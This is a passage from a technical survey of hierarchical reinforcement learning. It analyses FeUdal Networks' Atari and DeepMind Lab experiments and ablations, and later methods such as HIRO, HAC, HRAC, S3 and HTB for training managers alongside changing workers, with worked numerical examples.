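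Because the groups take turns, the manager uses every observation and can adjust its goal at every step. Running it only at every tenth step would also have slowed it down, but it would have missed nine out of ten observations. *Dilated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), published some months later, stacks several layers with this kind of connection. In a three-layer example, the connections go back 1, 2 and 4 steps.

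### Directions and destinations

FuN's manager sets goals as directions in the latent space, rather than as particular points for the worker to reach. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can more reliably shift the latent state in a given direction than bring it to an arbitrary point, which might be far away or impossible to reach.

Directions are also easier to reuse than destinations. A worker that has learned to increase one coordinate of the latent state may be able to do so from both (10, 10) and (200, 50), but reaching the destination (10, 20) would require different behaviour from each starting point. Vezhnevets and colleagues give the examples of evading an enemy and swimming up for air, which are useful in many situations within a game. They also tested destinations, which worked less well.

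The compass commands in the 1992 maze had the same advantage over the 128 destinations in Robertson's gridworld. FuN's directions are like those commands, but they apply in a space that the agent learns, and they vary continuously instead of being limited to four.

The disadvantage of using a direction as a goal is that it has no end point. In the maze, a worker given the goal of going south finishes when it enters the next region, but FuN's worker never completes a goal. The manager also can't specify how far to go, so it has to change the goal at the right moment to stop the agent at a particular place.

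### What changed since 1992

| | The 1992 maze agent | FeUdal Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | Up to five fixed commands | Any direction in a learned latent space |
| When the manager sets a new one | When the agent enters a new region | At every step |
| Worker's reward | Obedience only | Obedience plus environment reward |
| When the worker disobeys | The manager learns nothing | The manager learns from where the agent went |
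| Manager's view | Only the current region | The full image, through shared perception |
| Learning method | Tables of Q-values | Neural networks and policy gradients |

FeUdal Networks (FuN) mainly keeps the separate learning signals and the slower manager from Dayan and Hinton's design. Its manager still decides what the worker should achieve without specifying how, and it learns from the environment reward alone. Unlike the managers in the maze, FuN's manager decides as often as its worker does. It is slower because it evaluates each goal by the change in state over ten steps and updates each part of its memory once every ten steps.

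FuN keeps little of the original information hiding. Its manager receives the full image and has a memory, so different situations are much less likely to look identical to it, but it lacks the simplicity that made the top level of the maze agent so quick to train. The two levels share a perception network, which avoids learning to process images twice but means that any change to the network alters the input to both.

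These changes make it harder to tell what the hierarchy contributes. In the maze, a block manager couldn't have solved the task alone, because it received no reward for doing so unless its own manager told it to search. FuN's worker has the full image, a memory and the environment reward, which is everything a flat agent would have. If FuN learns faster than a flat agent, the improvement could come from the manager's choice of goals, the frequent intrinsic reward, or the manager's longer memory and higher discount factor.

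## What the FeUdal Networks experiments found

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested FuN on Atari games and 3D memory tasks, mostly against a flat agent built from similar parts. They also removed or replaced parts of FuN one at a time, which few earlier researchers had done with a hierarchical agent.

### How they compared the agents

The flat baseline was an LSTM agent that had the same convolutional layers as FuN and also repeated each action for four frames. Its LSTM had 316 units, compared with 256 in each of FuN's two levels, so the two agents had about the same number of parameters. Both learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient method in which many copies of the agent (32 here) play in parallel and update one shared network.

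For each method, the researchers ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust. They varied the learning rate and a bonus for keeping the policy random. For FuN, they also varied α, the weight on the worker's intrinsic reward. Each published learning curve averages the five experiments with the highest final scores.

Picking the best 5 of 100 runs shows what an agent can do when its settings suit the game, but not how reliably it does so. It also favours methods with erratic results. If the scores of two methods both averaged 1,000 and followed bell curves with standard deviations of 100 and 300, the best five runs would average about 1,200 for the first method and 1,600 for the second.

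The flat baseline was trained on stretches of 40 steps, and FuN on stretches of 400. The baseline did significantly worse on the Atari games with stretches of 100, so the shorter stretches weren't simply a handicap. Still, FuN differed from the baseline both in having a manager and in how far back it could learn from its memory.

### Montezuma's Revenge

FuN solved the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, worth 400 points, in under 200 million steps. The flat agent needed more than 300 million and then stayed at that score until about 900 million. FuN moved straight on to other rooms and scored up to 2,600.

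The difference is large, and Vezhnevets and colleagues had searched harder for good settings for the baseline, a flat agent, than for FuN. With the usual range of learning rates, the baseline had made no visible progress. However, its discount factor was 0.99, against 0.999 for FuN's manager, so it gave far less weight to distant rewards. The researchers tried many configurations of the baseline, but the only example they give is a wider range of learning rates. A flat agent with a discount factor of 0.999 might have closed some of the gap.

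FuN still learned slowly in absolute terms. At four frames per step, 200 million steps is about five months of continuous play. The h-DQN agent, which got its subgoals from an object detector, had earned around 400 points after about 4 million steps. Learning subgoals probably added many steps to FuN's training, but it doesn't explain the whole difference because the two systems also used different learning algorithms.

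To interpret the manager's goals, the researchers took each state in the first room and found the later state that best matched the direction of the manager's goal. They counted a later state as a subgoal if many earlier goals pointed to it. The states that goals pointed to most often were useful waypoints to the key, and two were close to places Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen by hand, the ladder and the key.

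FuN therefore learned sensible subgoals without an object detector. It is less clear whether these subgoals led it to the key in the first place. The manager shifts its goals towards movements that preceded unexpectedly high returns, so we would expect those goals to point at the ladder and the key once the agent had collected the key a few times. FuN's score rose earlier than the baseline's, but the learning curves don't show whether it found the key sooner or learned faster after finding it.

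Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledge that a flat agent with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states had already greatly improved the best results on this game. They thought FuN could also use such bonuses.

### Ten other Atari games

On the other games, the researchers tried discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 for both the flat agent and FuN's manager, and kept the worker's at 0.95.

| Game | Result |
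|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar | FuN far ahead, with a manager discount factor of 0.99 |
| Frostbite | FuN ahead by a factor of about seven, with a manager discount factor of 0.95 |
| Enduro | Every version of the flat agent failed completely |
| Hero, Space Invaders | About equal |
| Seaquest, Breakout | Flat agent ahead, with a discount factor of 0.95 |
| Alien | Flat agent ahead, whichever discount factor it used |

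Vezhnevets and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to how far ahead the player needs to look. *Ms. Pacman*, *Amidar* and *Gravitar* are known to require long-term reasoning. In *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, the flat agent did best with the lower discount factor, which suggests that pursuing immediate rewards is enough.

*Frostbite* doesn't fit this explanation as well. FuN's best version there used a discount factor of 0.95 at both levels, so a reward 50 steps away counted for 0.08 of its value, compared with 0.61 at a discount factor of 0.99. FuN can't have won by giving more weight to distant rewards. The researchers describe *Frostbite* as a game that needs good exploration, and the goals or the intrinsic reward may have helped with that. They offer no explanation for *Alien*, where the discount factor made no meaningful difference.

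Most of these experiments do not test learning from sparse rewards. In *Ms. Pacman*, for instance, the player earns points almost from the first move. *Enduro* comes closer to such a test, because the player has to accelerate and steer for a long time before overtaking another car and scoring.

In *Seaquest*, the worker clearly learned distinct behaviours in response to the manager's goals, yet the flat agent scored higher, so a hierarchy shouldn't be judged by how sensible its subgoals look. The researchers recorded goals from the manager, then held one fixed for a whole episode and watched what the worker did. Different goals sent the player's submarine to different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air.

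### Memory tasks

Vezhnevets and colleagues also used four tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment that the agent sees in first person:

- In the water maze, the agent searches a pool for a hidden platform. After finding it, the agent starts again from a random place, but the platform stays where it was until the end of the episode.
- In the T-maze, the agent chooses between two objects, one worth 1 point and the other −1. It then returns to the start and faces the same choice again.
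- A variation on the T-maze changes the length of the corridors from one attempt to the next.
- In the non-match task, the agent sees an object in one room, earns 1 point for touching a pad, and moves to a second room with two objects. The object that it hasn't seen is worth 10 points and the matching one −10. Choosing at random would earn an average of 1 point per trial, while perfect memory would earn 11.

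FuN learned faster and scored higher than the flat agent on these tasks. In the water maze, it first searched at various distances from the centre. After finding the platform, it searched along a circle that passed through the platform's location. It seems to have remembered the distance from the centre, if not the exact spot. The flat agent circled at roughly the same distance every time and didn't appear to use its memory.

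This is good evidence that FuN as a whole can remember useful information for longer. It is weaker evidence that managers and subgoals helped, because FuN also had a slow memory and much longer training sequences. When gradients pass through only 40 steps, an LSTM cannot directly learn to store something it will need 60 steps later.

### Comparisons with other hierarchical agents

FuN also played the four Atari games on which Bacon and colleagues had tested option-critic. After 200 million steps, FuN's score was similar to option-critic's on *Seaquest*, twice as high on *Ms. Pacman*, more than three times as high on *Zaxxon* and more than 20 times as high on *Asterix*.

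Part of the difference between FuN's and option-critic's scores may come from FuN's better underlying learning method rather than its subgoals. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that option-critic scored about as well as the original DQN, while their own flat baseline was much stronger than DQN. They took option-critic's scores for *Asterix* and *Zaxxon* from the published graphs rather than running it themselves.

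*Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, 2019) compared FuN with an agent whose manager gives the worker three subgoals at once. The new agent scored nearly twice as much as FuN on *Alien* and reached the same best score on *Montezuma's Revenge* in fewer steps, but FuN did better on *Frostbite*. It isn't clear whether Xing retrained FuN or reused published results.

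Xing also reports that on *Alien* and *Frostbite* all the hierarchical agents scored far below Ape-X, a flat agent designed to learn from a very large number of parallel games. Ape-X had more experience to learn from, so this is a poor test of hierarchy, but it does show that FuN's sevenfold win over one flat agent on *Frostbite* doesn't extend to every flat agent.

### Transfer to a different action rate

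If the manager decides only how the latent state should change, it might be reusable with a worker that has a different body or acts at a different speed. Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for evidence of this by training agents with each action repeated for four frames, then continuing their training without the repeats.

Each decision now covered a quarter of the time, so the researchers raised both the goal horizon and the manager's number of memory groups from 10 to 40. They also adjusted the discount factors. A factor of 0.99 per four-frame step, for example, corresponds to 0.99^¼, or about 0.9975, per frame. They compared the transferred FuN agent with a flat LSTM agent transferred in a similar way, and with FuN and LSTM agents trained without repeats from the start.

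The transferred FuN agent did significantly better than all the others. Earlier training helped FuN in every game tested, while it helped the flat agent only in *Ms. Pacman*. But the researchers transferred all of FuN, including the worker and the shared perception network, so they didn't show that the manager was responsible for the benefit.

In a master's thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, *Feudal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Augenstein (2019) set out to test transfer between bodies. The worker had to balance poles of different lengths and weights on carts of different weights. It had no actual manager, but received a constant instruction of 1 to represent a trained manager, or of 0.00001 or −0.00001 to represent an untrained one.

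Augenstein concludes that workers learned faster under the "trained" manager. But the thesis also says the "untrained" group converged in fewer steps, though to a lower peak, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. In any case, an instruction close to zero makes FuN's worker act almost at random. The experiment mainly compared a large constant with a tiny one. Whether a trained manager can work with a new body remains untested.

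### Removing one part at a time

In the first ablation, Vezhnevets and colleagues kept FuN's architecture but trained the manager with gradients from the worker's actions and removed the worker's intrinsic reward. The result is close to a flat agent with FuN's fast and slow memories, because its "goals" have no set meaning. It learned to some degree but did significantly worse than FuN, so the architecture alone doesn't explain FuN's results. The ablation made both changes at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered more.

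The next variant, whose manager learned by an ordinary policy gradient, also did significantly worse. This result supports the transition policy gradient more directly than its mathematical derivation does.

The version that used destinations as goals also performed significantly worse, although the researchers adjusted the intrinsic reward to suit those goals and left the rest of the agent unchanged.

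Under strict reward hiding, a worker trained on intrinsic reward alone did better than any of the three variants above, but worse than the full agent, whose worker also received environment reward. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the lower levels could learn everything they needed by obeying their managers, but survival in an Atari game can depend on small details of timing, which a direction in latent space may not convey.

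The best value of α, the weight on the intrinsic reward, varied by game. With the other settings fixed, scores on *Gravitar* and *Amidar* clearly rose as α approached its maximum of 1. On other games, a lower value could be better.

The largest failure came when an ordinary LSTM replaced the manager's dilated one. The agent "fails catastrophically", most likely because gradients became unmanageable over the long sequences used. FuN as designed therefore needs the dilated LSTM's slow memory, but this doesn't prove that all managers do. An ordinary LSTM might have worked with shorter sequences, as it did in the flat baseline.

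The slow memory, a dilated LSTM, wasn't sufficient either. A flat agent built around it and trained on 400-step sequences generally did worse than both FuN and the ordinary LSTM agent. This is evidence against the idea that FuN did better only because it trained on longer sequences.

The most surprising result was that reducing the goal horizon from ten steps to one hurt performance less than the other ablations did. With the shorter horizon, the manager learned from the change over a single step, so its goals no longer described where the agent should be several steps later. If long-lasting commands were the main source of FuN's advantage, as they are in the corridor example, this should have been one of the most damaging changes.

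Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that even a manager with such a short horizon learns something about the environment that helps the worker. The manager still had a slow memory and its own training signal. The result suggests that training the two levels separately matters more than temporal abstraction in the goals.

### The missing flat agent

None of the ablations gave a flat agent an intrinsic reward. FuN's worker receives feedback at every step, and that alone might help the network learn useful features of the game, even if the manager's choice of goals matters little.

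Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues ran this comparison for a related agent in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Every 100 steps, the agent's manager chose one of 32 feature maps, which are the outputs of pattern detectors in the perception network. The worker earned an intrinsic reward for changing that map's activity, plus some environment reward.

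This agent reached about the same best score as FuN on *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than a fifth as many observations. Its best scores on *Ms. Pacman*, *Asterix* and *Zaxxon* were lower than FuN's. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different versions of the Atari environment, one of which skipped frames at random.

When Dilokthanakul and colleagues removed the intrinsic reward but kept the manager, the agent performed like their flat baseline. They later found that a flat A3C agent trained on the same mixture of intrinsic and environment reward could match the hierarchical agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*. They revised their paper to say that the manager's decisions did not contribute significantly to the hierarchical agent's success.

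That finding may not apply to FuN, whose manager chooses from a continuous range of directions and learns in a different way. Under strict reward hiding, where the worker receives only intrinsic reward, FuN's worker did fairly well but the feature-control worker did very poorly, perhaps because 32 possible commands gave it too little control. Still, the finding shows why FuN should be compared with a flat agent that receives a comparable intrinsic reward, or with a version of FuN whose goals are chosen at random. Without such a comparison, the 2017 results can't establish that the manager's choices were responsible for the gains.

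Dilokthanakul and colleagues also found that training their worker on sequences of 100 steps instead of 20 greatly raised the agent's score on *Montezuma's Revenge* but erased its advantage over the flat baseline on *Frostbite*.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

Vezhnevets and colleagues did not release their code, so other researchers have had to rebuild FuN from the paper. No one appears to have independently reproduced its *Montezuma's Revenge* score.

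A public reimplementation by lweitkamp, *feudalnets-pytorch*, includes one run of *Pong* for 13 million frames and one of *Breakout* for 100 million. Performance on *Breakout* was "a bit off", possibly because the learning rate stayed constant or other settings were wrong. lweitkamp thought that testing more games or repeating the runs would be too expensive. The runs show that the published description is complete enough to build a working agent. They don't test the main claims, because *Breakout* is one of the games on which the original FuN lost to its baseline.

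In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used an adapted FuN as a baseline in Crafter, a 2D game similar to Minecraft. The agent has to achieve goals that build on one another, such as collecting wood, then making a table, then a pickaxe. They gave FuN's manager a description of the current goal and trained every agent for 250,000 steps, with five runs each.

FuN collected wood in 73% of attempts but made a wooden pickaxe in only 11%. A flat agent that used a language model to choose its actions succeeded in 80% and 75% of attempts, respectively. The language model had prior knowledge that FuN lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. The training was also very short compared with that of the original FuN agent, which took hundreds of times as many steps to solve the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

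## Training a manager while its worker changes, 2017 to 2026

FeUdal Networks learned from each stretch of play once and then discarded it, which helps explain why it needed hundreds of millions of steps. Off-policy methods store and reuse experience, so they usually need far fewer steps. But a manager that learns from stored experience has a problem that a flat agent doesn't, because the worker keeps changing and old records of how it responded to commands become misleading.

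### Why old experience goes stale

Suppose a manager commands an untrained worker to move 5 metres down a corridor, and the worker moves 1 metre. The manager's memory now contains a record in which the command "5" moved the agent 1 metre and earned no reward. Later the worker learns to carry out the command exactly, but the manager keeps training on the old record and so undervalues the command.

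To the manager, the worker is part of the environment. The chance that a command takes the agent from one state to another depends on the worker's policy, so it changes whenever the worker learns. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) points out that exploration makes it worse, because a worker that adds random noise to its actions may miss subgoals it could otherwise reach.

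The worker's own records can stay valid. If fixed formulas determine its goals and rewards between the manager's decisions, learning at either level does not change the consequences of an action in a given state.

The simplest remedy is to train the levels separately, as Jameson did when he froze his pole-balancing worker. Klissarov and colleagues describe a common version in which the higher level chooses options at random while the agent learns them. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) removes the problem by making the lower level a fixed controller that does no learning. The manager then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, but somebody has to design the controller.

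Another remedy is to make the manager learn more slowly than the worker. The convergence proof by Manenti and Iannelli requires the ratio of the manager's step size to the worker's to shrink towards zero, so that the worker can adapt before the manager changes much. In their gridworld, making the manager learn faster sped up the agent's learning, but making it learn too fast could keep the agent from finding the best policy. The proof also requires both levels to learn from experience produced by their current policies, so it doesn't cover a manager that trains on old experience.

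### HIRO's goals and rewards

Nachum and colleagues designed HIRO (hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction) so that a manager could learn from records made with earlier versions of its worker. The manager sets a new goal every *c* steps and learns from the environment reward. The worker receives only intrinsic reward, as in Dayan and Hinton's maze. Both levels use TD3, an off-policy method for continuous actions. TD3 learns to estimate Q-values and trains a separate network to choose actions with high estimates.

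A HIRO goal is a desired change in the raw observation, such as the coordinates of a robot's body. If the manager sets goal *g* in state *s*, the worker should reach s + g. After each step, a fixed rule updates the goal so that the destination stays in the same place:

g′ = s + g − s′

The worker's reward is minus the distance that remains:

r = −‖ s + g − s′ ‖

Suppose the goal is (5, 0) and the robot moves by (2, 1). The remaining goal is (3, −1), and the reward is −√(3² + 1²), or about −3.16. Standing still would have earned −5. If the robot now moves by (3, −1), it reaches the destination and the reward is 0.

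This reward, unlike FuN's cosine reward, depends on how far the robot moves, so the manager can set a particular place for the robot to stop. Raw coordinates also keep the same meaning throughout training, so the feedback is useful from the start.

### Relabelling old commands

Before HIRO trains its manager on an old record, it replaces the recorded goal, looking for one that would make the current worker take the actions the old worker took. The states, actions and environment rewards in the record stay the same.

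The score for a candidate goal g̃ is

−½ Σ ‖ aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) ‖²

where aᵢ is the recorded action at step *i* and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose there. The candidate goal changes from step to step according to the same fixed rule as before. HIRO scores ten candidates: the original goal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random goals close to that change. It keeps the one with the highest score.

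For example, a record might contain a single action, in which the manager set a goal of moving 5, the old worker pushed with a force of 0.2, and the robot moved 2. The current worker would push with 0.5 for a goal of 5, 0.3 for a goal of 3, and 0.2 for a goal of 2. The squared differences from the recorded push are 0.09, 0.01 and 0, so HIRO changes the goal to 2, which gives the smallest difference. The new goal needn't match the distance the robot moved. If the current worker pushed with 0.2 only for a goal of 4, HIRO would choose 4.

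Nachum and colleagues also tried importance weighting, a standard correction that keeps the original goal but weights each record by how likely the current worker is to repeat the recorded actions. The weight is a product of one ratio per step, so small differences compound. Ten ratios of 0.8 give a weight of 0.11, while ten of 1.2 give 6.2. Such large variation in the weights made the learning signal too noisy.

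Relabelling is only approximate. All ten candidates may fit poorly, and even a small difference in the first action could take the current worker to states that aren't in the record. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addressed the second problem by using a learned model of the environment to simulate where the current worker would go.

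### How well HIRO worked

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which walks by applying torques to its joints. It had four tasks:

- In Ant Maze, it walks around a U-shaped corridor.
- In Ant Push, a movable block stands between it and the target. Walking straight ahead pushes the block into the only way through, so the ant has to walk around to the left and push the block aside.
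- In Ant Fall, it pushes a block into a chasm and walks across.
- In Ant Gather, it earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb.

In the first three tasks, the ant succeeds if it is within 5 units of the target at the end of a 500-step episode. The table gives success rates, except for Ant Gather, where it gives the score. Each figure is for the best policy found in 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs.

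| Agent | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall | Ant Gather |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HIRO | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 3.02 |
| HIRO with a learned goal space | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| HIRO with cosine rewards | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| HIRO with a version of FuN's manager update | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| All three changes ("FuN") | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The zeros for FeUdal Networks come from approximations of FuN's main ideas, which Nachum and colleagues added to HIRO because there was no official code to run. They left out FuN's dilated LSTM because these tasks don't require memory. The original FuN also learned from images, with a different algorithm and far more experience, so these results are a poor test of FuN as a whole. They are better evidence about its individual design choices, of which the learned goal space hurt performance most.

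A flat agent made almost no progress on any of the tasks, a result that *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) later investigated. The three navigation tasks don't have sparse rewards, since the environment reward at every step is minus the distance to the target. Ant Push is difficult because this reward misleadingly favours walking straight into the block.

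Relabelling the old goals mattered less than the theory might suggest. It gave a significant benefit on Ant Push and Ant Fall, but Nachum and colleagues found that training on the old goals unchanged "can do quite well". One possible reason is that old records gradually drop out of the memory, which held 200,000 entries for each level.

They also tried training the worker on random goals for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This version did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker has to learn new behaviour as the ant reaches new places, but better on Ant Gather, which requires much the same movement throughout. Learning alongside a changing worker therefore still seems to hinder the manager, even with relabelling.

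### Training as if the worker were perfect

Levy and colleagues independently developed hierarchical actor-critic (HAC) at about the same time as HIRO. HIRO adapts old records to the current worker, while HAC edits them to show what a perfect worker would have done. Because a perfect worker would not change, the manager's training problem stays the same as the real worker improves.

HAC can have several levels. Each level receives a goal state from above and has at most *H* attempts to reach it. The lowest level takes primitive actions, and every other level sets subgoals for the one below. In the robotics tasks, the three-level agents used *H* = 10, so each level only had to learn sequences of at most ten decisions, although the whole agent could take up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 actions.

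Every level above the lowest receives a reward of −1 for each subgoal it sets until it reaches its own goal, and then 0. As in Dayan and Hinton's maze, this uniform penalty does not indicate where the goal is. HAC therefore adds three kinds of edited record.

**Hindsight actions** replace the subgoal in the manager's record with the state the worker reached. Suppose a robot starts at 0 in a corridor with a flag at 20. The manager sets a subgoal of 8, but the worker stops at 3. The record becomes "subgoal 3, reached 3, reward −1", as if the manager had set a subgoal of 3 and a perfect worker had reached it.

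**Hindsight goals** replace the goal instead. If the robot ends the episode at 17, HAC copies the records and changes the goal in each copy to 17. The last copy then earns the reward of 0, so each level has an example of success even though the robot never reached the flag. This extends hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues developed for flat agents in 2017.

**Subgoal tests** give the manager data on subgoals that are too distant for the worker to reach within *H* steps. The hindsight actions include only subgoals that the worker has reached in that time, so without the tests the manager's network may overvalue more distant ones. HAC tests a subgoal in 30% of cases by switching off the exploration noise in the levels below. If those levels miss the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −*H*.

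The value of a subgoal that is always out of reach falls to −H, because the manager has only penalties to learn from. If the worker can't reach a subgoal yet but could learn to, the manager learns from both penalties and hindsight records. For example, if H = 5 and nine hindsight records suggest a value of −2 while one failed test gives −5, the average is −2.3. The manager then slightly prefers subgoals that the worker can already reach, without ruling out the others.

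Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels on gridworlds, a pendulum, a robot arm and two ant tasks. Three levels did better than two on every task, and two did better than one. The one-level agents also used hindsight goals, so the comparison was fairer than most earlier ones and tested sparse reward more directly than HIRO's did. However, hindsight goals require the agent to know which state it is supposed to reach, so they wouldn't by themselves help an agent like Dayan and Hinton's, which has to search for an unknown goal.

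The two-level version of HAC also outperformed HIRO on the pendulum, the robot arm and one ant task. HAC uses hindsight goals and HIRO doesn't use them at either level, so the comparison doesn't show which way of editing the manager's records is better. The ablations tested only the penalties. Without them, managers set subgoals that the levels below couldn't reach. When HAC penalised every miss, including those caused by exploration noise, it did much worse than with the normal tests. Levy and colleagues suggest that managers then chose subgoals that were too close and had to learn longer sequences of them.

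HAC and HIRO have opposite weaknesses. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's manager may have to wait for a competent worker before it can learn anything useful. Wang, Tang and colleagues object that HAC's edited subgoals don't fit the current worker. In the corridor, the edited record "asked for 3, reached 3" may be true of a perfect worker, while the current worker still stops at 1 when asked for 3.

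HAC also works only if the route to a subgoal doesn't affect the manager's reward. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, give an example in which two workers reach the same place but collect rewards of 1 and 10 on the way. Because their rewards differ, the two records aren't interchangeable even after the subgoal is replaced with the place they reached. HAC avoids this problem by counting only the number of subgoals, while HIRO can use any environment reward.

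### What a learned goal space can lose

Raw coordinates make good goals for a simulated ant, but raw images are less practical because the manager would have to produce one as a target. A smaller, learned goal space would be easier to use, but it might leave out something the manager needs to specify. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) worked out how much reward an agent could lose as a result.

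They compared two ideal agents. One manager can choose any possible behaviour for the worker for the next *c* steps. The other can only name a point in the goal space, which the worker turns into behaviour. The loss is the largest difference between their values in any state:

loss = max over s of [ V\*(s) − V_goal(s) ]

In the simplest case, the manager sets a goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and action, some goal makes the worker produce nearly the same distribution of next states as that action. "Nearly" means that the two distributions never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event. Then

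loss ≤ 2γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the size of the largest possible reward. The goal space doesn't have to distinguish every action, only those with different effects.

With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.8, and the largest possible loss is 20. With γ = 0.99 and the same error, the bound is 198 out of a possible 200, which guarantees almost nothing. The goal space must therefore be extremely accurate for the bound to be useful in long tasks.

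Nachum, Gu and colleagues proved a similar result for goals that last *c* steps, in which ε is a weighted average of the errors over those steps. Their formula simplifies to

loss ≤ 2γ R_max ε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ) ]

For γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the coefficient of ε falls from 180 to about 28. But a small ε is harder to achieve, because the goals must be able to produce every useful ten-step behaviour rather than every useful single action.

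The result also suggests how to train the goal space. One network maps each state to a point, and another predicts where in that space the agent will end up, given a state and the next *c* actions. Training moves the points for states the agent reached closer to the prediction and the points for randomly chosen states further away. The space therefore comes to represent what the agent's actions can change. The guarantee applies only if the error is small for every state and behaviour, but training reduces the average error over stored experience.

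In tests with HIRO's training procedure, this was the only learned goal space that came close to hand-picked x and y coordinates on tasks harder than steering a simple point. Agents made no progress with most of the others, including one trained only through the task's reward. The method also recovered something close to the x and y coordinates when the ant's position came from a small overhead image. When the ant had to push a block through a maze, the goal space gave more weight to the block's position than to the ant's.

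These results suggest that learned goals failed in the HIRO experiments because of how the agent learned them. The bound does not show whether the agent will find the best policy its goals allow, and it assumes the worker has already learned to pursue them.

### Subgoals the worker can reach

A good goal space still contains plenty of impossible subgoals. Two points on either side of a wall may be a metre apart in coordinates but a hundred steps apart for the ant. HRAC, which Wang, Tang and colleagues describe, learns from past routes to estimate the number of steps *d* between the agent and a subgoal. The manager then receives a penalty in proportion to

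max(d − c, 0)

With c = 10, a subgoal 8 steps away costs nothing, while one 14 steps away costs 4 units.

HIGL, another method, also picks landmarks from the agent's memory, favouring states that are far apart or rarely visited. It finds a short route through them to the final goal and steers the manager towards the first landmark, much as Kaelbling's gridworld agent did in 1993. Wang, Tang and colleagues noticed that HIGL kept subgoals near the landmark without ensuring that the worker could reach them from its current position. They separated closeness to the landmark from reachability so that the designer could balance the two.

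Srivastava and Jerath (2026) argue in *S3* (stable subgoal selection) that managers should also avoid subgoals with unpredictable outcomes. During training, a separate network learns to predict the distribution of states the worker might reach *c* steps after receiving a subgoal. This distribution can include several distinct outcomes, such as pushing a block into place or getting it stuck. Its total variance combines the spread around each outcome with the distance between the outcomes.

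Suppose the ant is equally likely to end up near 0 or near 4, with a variance of 0.25 around each. The average is 2, and both 0 and 4 are 2 away from it, so the total variance is 0.25 + 2² = 4.25. A subgoal that reliably takes the ant close to 4 would have a variance of only 0.25.

In Srivastava and Jerath's algorithm, the manager's reward for a subgoal is

environment reward + β (previous variance − current variance)

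With β = 0.1, changing from a subgoal with variance 0.25 to one with variance 4.25 lowers the reward by 0.4, and changing back raises it by 0.4. These adjustments largely cancel over an episode, which is why Srivastava and Jerath say that they don't alter the best policy. That guarantee may not hold exactly, because the manager's network doesn't receive the previous variance as an input and so can't predict the later bonuses from choosing an uncertain subgoal.

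They added this reward to HRAC and trained each agent for 5 million steps, with five runs per task:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

The improvement on Ant Fall is large, and since S3 is HRAC with one addition, it is good evidence that the addition helped there. It makes sense that predictability would matter most on a task where a slightly misplaced block ruins the attempt. The other differences are well within the variation between runs.

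A manager could also make outcomes predictable by setting subgoals that require the worker to do almost nothing. Srivastava and Jerath checked for this in Ant Push and found that, during training, the worker's end positions moved closer to the subgoals and away from the area where a push would permanently block the route. They also varied the goal horizon in Ant Maze and found that ten steps worked best, twenty was comparable, and learning became unstable at fifty or more.

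Avoiding uncertainty might make a manager explore less. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals*, Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2025) combine subgoals from a diffusion model, which can generate a wide variety, with subgoals from a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. They report faster learning and better final performance than earlier hierarchical methods on continuous control tasks.

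### Keeping the original subgoal

Liu and Jing point out that when HIRO relabels a stale record, the manager learns the value of the new subgoal but gets no direct information about the one it originally chose. In the trained agents they examined, only 27.9% of the relabelled training inputs kept the original subgoal.

Their method, HTB, relies on the fact that a single primitive action has the same effect whichever worker chose it. It learns a value V_t(s, g) for pursuing subgoal *g* with *t* steps left before the manager's next decision. For a recorded action *a* that leads to state *s′* without ending the episode, the estimate moves towards

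Q_t(s, g, a) → r + V_{t−1}(s′, g′)

Here *r* is the environment reward and g′ is the remaining goal. If *t* is 1, the last term is instead the discounted value of the manager's next subgoal. HTB then evaluates Q_t at the action the *current* worker would take, which gives an up-to-date value for the original subgoal. With a horizon of ten, a step taken with six steps left uses the value for five steps left, and so on down to the manager's next decision. HTB gives these updates a weight of only 5% and trains mainly on multi-step rewards, with or without relabelling.

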